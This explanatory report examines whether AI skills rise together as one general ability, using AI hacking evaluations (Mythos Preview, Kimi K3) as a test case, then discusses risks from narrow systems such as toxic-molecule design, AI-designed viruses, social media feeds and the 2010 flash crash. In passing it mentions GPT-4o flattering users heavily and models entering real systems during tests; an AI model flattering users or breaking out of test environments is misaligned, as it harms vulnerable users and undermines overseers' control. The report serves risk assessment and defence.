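Models may do well across many tests simply because they are large. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with a much bigger sample of 4,395 openly available models. Each had taken 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as recognising sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable values), explained about 47%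 of the variation in that factor.

When Kearns then removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains only some of the agreement between tests. It also predicted scores on some tasks better than others, explaining 52% of the variation on a task about humorous alterations to names but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

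Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. His preferred statistical model includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. It yields two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of a single dominant one. However, when he used the S-shaped curve without size, the two largest factors had almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. The change in the curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the general factor, which shows how much the apparent number of abilities can depend on technical choices.

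Companies often don't publish the size of their leading models, so studies of those models use release date instead. In Krakauer's five-test data, removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. But this also removes real progress, since newer models tend to have better data and training methods.

A general score is a good guide to whether next year's models will be better than this year's at most things. It is less informative about which of two models released in the same month is better at biology, because much of its predictive power comes from the difference between old and new models.

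### Deep and contingent explanations

None of these results explains why skills rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes different work to improve. Models still improve at all of them because customers want models that can do many things and developers put in the work for each.

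Benchmark scores look much the same whether AI skills share a deep common cause or rise together only because companies invest in them together, but the difference matters for safety. If the cause is deep, a company couldn't build a model that was excellent at biology and poor at hacking, so a general score would remain a good warning of both. Otherwise, the score would work only while companies kept investing in the same mix of skills. A developer could push one skill far ahead of the rest while hardly changing the general score.

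AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned by predicting the next word in fairly unselected internet text, and they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on models that write software with little supervision, and these models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. They would have less reason to buy this data if progress in one field carried over freely to others. But the spending isn't conclusive, because training in those environments might also improve performance elsewhere.

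Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't seen in training. If the results still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which creates a selection effect.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) comes close to this kind of test. The researchers first found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten ordinary benchmarks. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. These involved completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' overall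 scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict.

When the patterns were images, however, the correlation with the standard average was only 0.09. This fits the contingent explanation better, but a correlation based on at most ten models is very uncertain. It may also reflect vision more than reasoning, since the models generally did worse on images than on text. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model intensively in different fields and measure how much each copy improved in the others. Tables of finished models can't show this, because developers have usually trained those models in many fields at once.

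If the contingent explanation is right, progress could continue on every benchmark as long as developers kept investing more data and computing power in each gain. If the deep explanation is right, work on one profitable skill could also strengthen dangerous skills that nobody had tried to improve.

### Why capability has no natural scale

Even a score that ranks models correctly may not show how much better one is than another. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals as temperature does, where a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably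 better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

The sizes of the gaps between models' ECI scores come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. Under that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark represents about as much extra capability as a rise from 88% to 95%, but the benchmark scores don't prove that these gains are equal. Lewis notes that a straight-line formula fits the data about as well, and it would space the models differently. The order of the models is more reliable. The correlation between models' ECI scores and their ranks is about 0.97, so replacing the scores with ranks would change little overall.

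Lewis's more serious concern is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, around the time models trained to reason at length appeared. Test designers were also releasing many new maths, coding and reasoning benchmarks, which suited those models. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The apparent acceleration could therefore be partly due to a change in the tests, although Lewis says the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

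Other scales have similar problems. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If time horizon were proportional to capability, this single update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis takes this as a sign that the scale shouldn't be read as proportional to capability.

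The objection does little to weaken the finding that skills rise together, because rank correlations depend only on the order of the models. It is a bigger problem for claims about amounts. A five-point gap between a model's maths and general scores may not mean the same thing at 120 as at 160, and a ten-point rise in the ECI may not always bring the same increase in economic output or in risk. Lewis considers economic measures the "least bad" summary of AI progress because they are closer to what people care about.

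### Test scores and social effects

All the AI studies of the general factor use test scores to explain or predict other test scores. Zhu does not study economic impact, even though four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. Research on people has gone beyond test scores. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

To establish something similar for AI, researchers would have to compare models' general scores with what happened after their release, such as changes in productivity or the number of successful cyberattacks. It would be hard to tell which model had caused a given change, because many are in use at once.

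## Hacking skill as a test case: by-product of general ability or a separate skill

Hacking is one of the few fields in which researchers can compare a model's general test scores with its skill at something dangerous, and then with real-world events. Two models from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether hacking skill is a by-product of general ability. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview to improvements in its broader abilities. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the leading models on general tests but did far worse than the best of them at hacking.

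### What each view predicts

A model might learn to hack as a by-product of getting better at skills that aren't considered dangerous, such as reading code, reasoning about it and keeping track of a long task. Hacking might instead be a separate skill that requires its own training material and practice, with progress elsewhere contributing little. These views apply Epoch AI's deep and contingent explanations to a single field.

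| Situation | Prediction if hacking is a by-product | Prediction if hacking is a separate skill |
|---|---|---|
| A new model's general score jumps | Its hacking score jumps about as far | Its hacking score may hardly move |
| Two models have the same general score | They are about equally good at hacking | One may be far better than the other |
| A developer removes hacking material from training | The model loses little of the skill | The model loses most of it |

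A third possibility, between these two, is that hacking is a by-product of programming skill in particular. A software engineering score would then predict it better than a general score.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first.

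Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model's hacking skill as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". "Agentic" means carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. Journalists reported a stronger version of this claim. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the dangers came from general improvements that every other leading company was also pursuing, not from specialised training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

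Even if that is right, the model may have been trained on a lot of text about hacking, because internet text includes security manuals and accounts of past attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, other datasets and text generated by models, so outsiders can't check how much of it was about hacking.

A hacker needs to find a flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit that takes advantage of it. Most hacking benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index called the Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was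 three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

If hacking were purely a by-product of general ability, Mythos Preview's general score should have been about as far ahead of trend as its hacking score. Epoch's public list has no general score for the model, but Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that rises by about 13.6 points a year. This lead of roughly five months is well within Epoch's interval for the model's lead in hacking.

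However, that trend covers only Anthropic's models. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that Claude models had risen from well below OpenAI's in general ability to slightly above them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this estimate in *Claude Mythos #3* but notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the analysis is meaningful.

A separate rough calculation gives a similar answer to Naam's. On one set of eleven evaluations, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview a general score of 158.3 and the later Claude Opus 4.8 a score 2.8 points lower, at 155.5. Epoch AI puts Opus 4.8 at 157.7 on the public index. If the same gap held there, Mythos Preview would score about 160.5, two points above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model on the public list when Anthropic made its announcement. The leading public score has been rising by 14 points a year, so two points is less than two months of progress.

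Epoch compared both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the same hacking trend, so it is fairer to compare general ability across companies too. On that basis, Mythos Preview was probably further ahead in hacking than in general ability. But the two indices are not strictly comparable, and Anthropic warns that the error bars on the model's general score are large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to test it, so the two leads could have been quite similar.

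Programming skill may explain any difference between a model's hacking skill and its general ability. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models have usually been better at software engineering, and worse at maths, than their general scores would suggest. Mythos Preview continued to improve at software engineering. Platformer reports that it scored 93.9% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. This fits with how Anthropic describes the model's hacking skill, which it credits to coding and reasoning rather than general ability.

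### Small general gains and sudden jumps in hacking

Among Anthropic's models, a small difference in general score could come with a very large difference in hacking skill. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 slightly better at hacking than Opus 4.7, whose general score was 1.4 points lower, but "much less capable" than Mythos Preview, whose general score was only 2.8 points higher.

The clearest example comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit, earning partial credit for progress. The most serious outcome is the ability to run any code within that part of the browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved this for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model on the leaderboard did so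 for two, using proprietary supporting software, and the rest for none.

The jump from zero to half with Mythos Preview could have come from steady progress in general ability, without any new skill. A full exploit requires a chain of steps, so small improvements in each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the chain. If there are ten steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will complete the chain 11% of the time, but at 95% it will complete the chain 60% of the time. Someone tracking only the general score would have expected a better model in April 2026, but could not have told that it would start completing these attacks.

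Mythos Preview's hacking skill also improved late in its development. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much better. Comparing the two versions' general scores would be a good test of the by-product view, because they are alike in so many other ways.

A later Anthropic model, which came in two forms called Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shows that a company can also separate hacking from general ability after training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has safeguards that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well on them as that weaker model does. Yet Fable 5 had the highest general score on Epoch's public index when Anthropic released it in June 2026. A general score may indicate what the underlying model can do, but it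 doesn't show how much of that ability users can access.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish its weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run the model. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skill. They used ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

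K3's general ability was close to that of the leading models. Epoch AI gives it a score of 157.3, eighth among all the models released by then, behind seven from OpenAI and Anthropic. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also lists Moonshot's best model third, after those of Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 had almost the same general score as Opus 4.8.

The table lists these general scores alongside the hacking results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and the more exact ExploitBench percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The general scores in the last row are for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the newest leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, but the hacking results in that row may come from different models.

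| Model | General score | ExploitBench score | Most serious outcome | Average steps in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 161.1 to 162.5 | 76.2% | 20 of 41, on average | 28.5 of 32 |

The models rank in the same order in every column except for the tie at zero, as the by-product view predicts. But the gaps differ greatly in size. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by about five points in general ability and eight percentage points on ExploitBench. The US models lead K3 by four or five points in general ability but by 44 percentage points on ExploitBench. This looks like good evidence that hacking is a separate skill.

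K3's poor hacking results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the models that were best at hacking. Any model will look poor at a skill when compared with models selected for that skill. A comparison with models that have about the same general score, such as Opus 4.8, would better test whether hacking is a separate skill.

The gap also looks much smaller when measured in time. K3's general score was 3.7 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's and 5.2 points below Fable 5's, equivalent to about three to four and a half months of progress at the leading edge. K3 averaged 17 steps in the network attack, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so K3 was about five months behind. In the exploit tests, almost every model other than Mythos Preview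 had also failed to achieve the most serious outcome on any task when Cheng and colleagues published their results in May.

K3 was therefore at most slightly further behind in hacking than in general ability. The difference between 0 and 20 is striking mainly because the leading models had begun to complete full exploits during those few months.

K3's general score of 157.3 may also overstate its general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use. If so, its hacking results are less surprising. Those results are also uncertain, because AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests and based their overall estimate of K3's hacking skill on ExploitBench alone.

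The Decoder offers an explanation that favours the separate-skill view. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of a stronger model, Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would have contained very little of it. K3 could then have acquired much of Fable's knowledge of programming and other subjects without learning to write exploits. This explanation would fit the results, but it depends on the accusation being true, and an ordinary delay of a few months would fit them too.

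### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot's next step was closer to an experiment. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, to make the model harder to misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

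Without the material on attacking computers, the model still kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it had gained over its predecessor, or about 83% of the improvement. If its hacking skill had depended mainly on that material, the score should have fallen back towards 33%. This is the best evidence in this comparison that most of the skill came from something else.

However, the raw percentages understate the loss. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On an S-shaped scale like the one behind Epoch's index, where gains near 100% count for more, the model lost about 27% of its improvement, compared with 17% in raw percentages. If the tasks it could no longer do were the hardest, the removal might have prevented more harm than either figure suggests.

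The result also does not show that the remaining skill came from general ability. Much of what a hacker needs to know appears in material unrelated to attacks, such as software manuals, bug reports and bug fixes. A filter for attack material could leave nearly all of that in place. Moonshot may also have given K3.1 Pro more programming practice than K3, which would raise its hacking score without making it better at, say, biology. The experiment tests whether hacking depends on attack material, so it cannot separate general ability from programming skill.

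Comparing K3.1 Pro's general scores with and without the removal would also help. If the scores were the same, a developer could reduce hacking skill without making the model much less useful to customers. If the removal also lowered the general scores, the two kinds of skill would be harder to separate, and companies would have less reason to try.

Together with the evidence from Mythos Preview, the result suggests that hacking skill is largely a by-product, probably of programming and reasoning more than of breadth, and depends to a smaller extent on specialised material. A general score is therefore useful for predicting roughly when models will become dangerous at hacking. It is a poor way to decide which of two current models to worry about, because a three-point difference may accompany anything from a slight advantage to a new ability to finish an attack.

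### What defenders found

Hacking skill can also benefit society, since an organisation can repair a flaw once it knows about it. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose after Project Glasswing began. Epoch AI found that the number of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

More flaws may have been found because of Mythos Preview's skill, because of the money spent on searching, or both. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an organisation that searches its code much harder than before will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. Earlier models could already do some of this work. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview,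 although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided.

The organisations that took part were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find any entirely new class of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch cautions that these organisations are not neutral, because they were partners of Anthropic and received free credits.

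The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one further vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and even a much better tool would find few vulnerabilities if few were left. A fairer test would be to have an older model and Mythos Preview search the same ordinary program on the same budget.

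Epoch concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This can save security staff a lot of time, so the model could be very useful in practice even if it finds few flaws that older tools would have missed.

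### What attackers did

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. He said every ransomware gang could then find and exploit new flaws at very little cost. His forecast focused on skill in one domain and how soon criminals could obtain it.

Attacks did increase at about that time. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers a November 24 report in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. People chose to carry out these attacks, unlike the incidents in which models entered real systems during tests.

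But the attackers did not use the methods Stamos had feared. The centre said that the attacks were of familiar kinds, but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Most of the damage therefore did not require the rare skill that set Mythos Preview apart.

Kimi K3's test results help explain how this could happen. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, but it completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for a criminal with thousands of possible targets, because each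 attempt costs little and a failure against one target does not prevent an attack on the next.

For attacks like these, a forecaster would have learned more from the price and availability of moderately skilled models than from the highest hacking score, which belonged to a model the public could not use. The highest score is more useful for predicting rarer attacks, in which someone uses a previously unknown flaw to break into a system whose owners have followed all the usual security advice.

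## How a narrow system can have large effects

Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 can hack, but they can also write essays and solve maths problems, so they aren't evidence of what a system with only one skill could do to society. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that one skill would be enough. In its example, a malicious expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model that was very good at biology, not AGI. Because AI's skills improve unevenly, the article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

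Some of the article's examples involve a narrow skill inside a broad model. Language models have taken work from translators, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, flattered users so heavily that it may have contributed to several suicides. These examples support the claim that a single skill can have large effects, but they don't show that a system with only that skill would have them. Programs that design molecules, rank social media posts, trade shares or predict protein structures are better tests, because most can do little else.

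### Stakes, reach and directness

A narrow system's impact depends on three factors:

- Stakes: how much damage or benefit one success brings.
- Reach: how many times the system acts, or on how many people.
- Directness: how little stands between the system's output and the world.

If directness means the share of outputs that take effect, a rough estimate is:

expected impact = stakes × reach × directness

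Suppose a program produces ten designs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being built and used, and each would do $100 million of damage if it were. The expected damage is $1 million, the same as from a social media feed that directly costs each of 100 million people one cent. But the design program could do at least $100 million of damage at once, so it matters more to anyone concerned with worst cases.

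Breadth does not appear in the formula. Skill mainly affects the stakes, because a more capable system can do harder and more consequential things. Reach and directness depend mostly on the people who deploy the system, although a broad system could increase directness by doing some of the work people would otherwise do.

### Biological and chemical design

Programs that design molecules can have very high stakes, because one successful design could in principle kill many people. The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, after the organisers of a Swiss government conference asked it to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the account he published with Fabio Urbina and two others in 2022. The company's program invented molecules and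 scored them, rewarding useful biological activity and penalising toxicity. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

Reversing a drug-design program to generate toxic molecules required no general intelligence, but it produced only a list of molecules on a computer. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the study that did this, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that anyone can reverse a program for designing safe drugs, but denies that this creates a realistic threat. He argues that such programs can't reliably predict whether a molecule is practical to make, and that a usable weapon needs many properties besides toxicity. He also sees no demand for anything deadlier than the nerve agent VX, since existing agents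 are deadly enough. If he is right, a shortage of toxic molecules was not what kept people from making chemical weapons.

Biological weapons are harder to dismiss as a risk than chemical weapons, which harm only the people they touch. A contagious virus can spread, so a single release could affect millions of people.

In recent years, AI has moved from designing single proteins to designing whole genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews this work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound to seven targets between 3 and 300 times more strongly than designs from earlier methods. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published an experiment with models that learn from DNA much as language models learn from text. The models produced nearly 300 designs for viruses that infect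 bacteria, according to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*. Sixteen worked, and these killed even bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the researchers had used as a template.

About 95% of the designs failed, and researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which ones. Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the successful viruses were also more than 90% similar to existing ones and dangerous only to *E. coli*. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers have confirmed that a new human pathogen designed by AI works. Designing a working protein, writing a genome, making a virus from it and making a dangerous virus are separate achievements, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

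People did everything in this experiment except write the genomes. They chose the template, made the viruses and tested them. The main objection to calling a narrow system dangerous is that it needs people to supply the generality it lacks, as it did here, and each step they take is an opportunity for someone to stop them. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order.

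However, skill at design can weaken some of these obstacles. Pappas reports that in 2025 Microsoft found AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could get past the checks on DNA orders, and researchers rushed to release software patches. The designers of the virus models had left out data on viruses that infect humans, but Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which other researchers partly restored the missing ability with further training.

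These tools are also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those, or about 8 of 13, were fully open source. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* now tracks such tools as a separate risk.

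### Raising the ceiling or widening access

General-purpose language models create a different kind of biological risk. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse, while biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm. He sets out what could happen without safeguards:

| | Without language models | With language models |
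|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause the harm that is already possible |
| With design tools | The most capable people can cause greater harm | More people can cause this greater harm |

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant that explained the subject and helped troubleshoot failed experiments might have changed the outcome. A design tool would probably have been less useful, because the cult's problem was carrying out known methods, not finding a deadlier agent.

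Experiments suggest that language models help novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and computer-based tasks. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times those of novices with only the internet.

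*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the process of making a virus. One group could use leading language models without the usual safety filters, while the other had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

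That is four people compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The language-model group generally got further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because written answers can't show everything a video can.

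Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial may understate how much they help now. Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, including one that measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. It also lists a small laboratory study from Anthropic that found no evidence of a benefit.

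*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show that general-purpose models attract more misuse than design tools do, because Anthropic can monitor requests to its own service, whereas nobody may notice what someone does with an open-source tool on a private computer.

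Language models and design tools are also becoming harder to separate. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models operate protein-design tools, suggests that leading models reduce the expertise needed for much of viral protein design. Chan and colleagues report that Claude has designed working proteins by itself. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) attributes much of AI's progress in biotechnology to specialised tools, so people may often be using a general-purpose model to access a narrow system's capabilities.

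A design tool and a language model could be much more dangerous together than either would be alone. Suppose the design tool made the worst attack ten times as harmful, and the language model enabled ten times as many people to attempt one. If those people could also use the design tool, the expected harm would rise a hundredfold.

Whether breadth or skill in a single area matters more depends on the attacker. Experts and governments already have broad knowledge, staff and laboratories, so a large improvement in a single biological skill could matter most to them. Novices lack almost all of these and need help with many different tasks, so breadth matters more for them. Even for novices, though, breadth of advice is a weaker predictor than the 4.16 figure suggests, because the physical work is still difficult.

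### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what to show each person, such as the next video or the order of posts in a feed. A single choice matters very little, but a large platform's system makes these choices for hundreds of millions of people, many times a day, and its output goes almost directly to the screen.

Researchers have tested the political effects of social media feeds by changing them for randomly chosen users, with mixed results. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises two experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts. Neither made people's attitudes less polarised.

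In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to quoted extracts from the paper. The experiment detected no change in which party people supported.

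Switching the algorithm off had little effect, which may help explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, although differences between the platforms may also have mattered. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, the algorithmic feed led people to follow more conservative activists. They could still see those activists' posts after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes that happened when people first used it.

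In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people, without the platform's help, for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing more posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy increased people's dislike of the other party, and showing fewer reduced it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of its ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platforms and time spent using them.

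These effects are modest for each person, but they can add up. If ten million people responded to X's algorithm as the participants did, 470,000 of them would change their political priorities. One algorithm can push a whole population in the same direction, whereas thousands of human editors would make different choices and their biases might partly cancel out.

People are arguably again responsible for most of this effect, since users write the posts and the company's staff decide what the algorithm should reward. That is a good reason to blame the company rather than the software, but the effect is just as large. The role people play also makes skill alone a poor predictor here. Someone who knew only how accurately X's algorithm predicted clicks could not have worked out its political effect, because that also depended on which posts the algorithm promoted and how many people saw them.

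### The 2010 flash crash

Automated trading shows how much damage a simple program can do when nothing checks its decisions before they take effect. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September.

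According to the regulators, an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, which pushed prices down further. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

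An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The selling program was hardly intelligent. It followed one rule, and a better program would have accounted for the price. The damage came from giving it direct access to an important market without requiring a person to approve each order. Bengio and colleagues list similar factors that influence the risk of losing control of AI: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it is permitted to do.

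People supplied the general intelligence in this case too. The investment company's staff chose the rule and could have set a minimum price. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he intended to cancel, and US prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. Economists still disagree about how much each party was to blame. But people exercised judgement mostly before and after the crash. During the crucial seconds, the programs acted too quickly for anyone to correct them, so the help came from another narrow system, the automatic pause.

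The crash supports the view that adoption matters more than capability or generality. Someone assessing the danger beforehand would have learned a lot from a description of what the selling program had permission to do, but little from a test of its skill.

### AlphaFold

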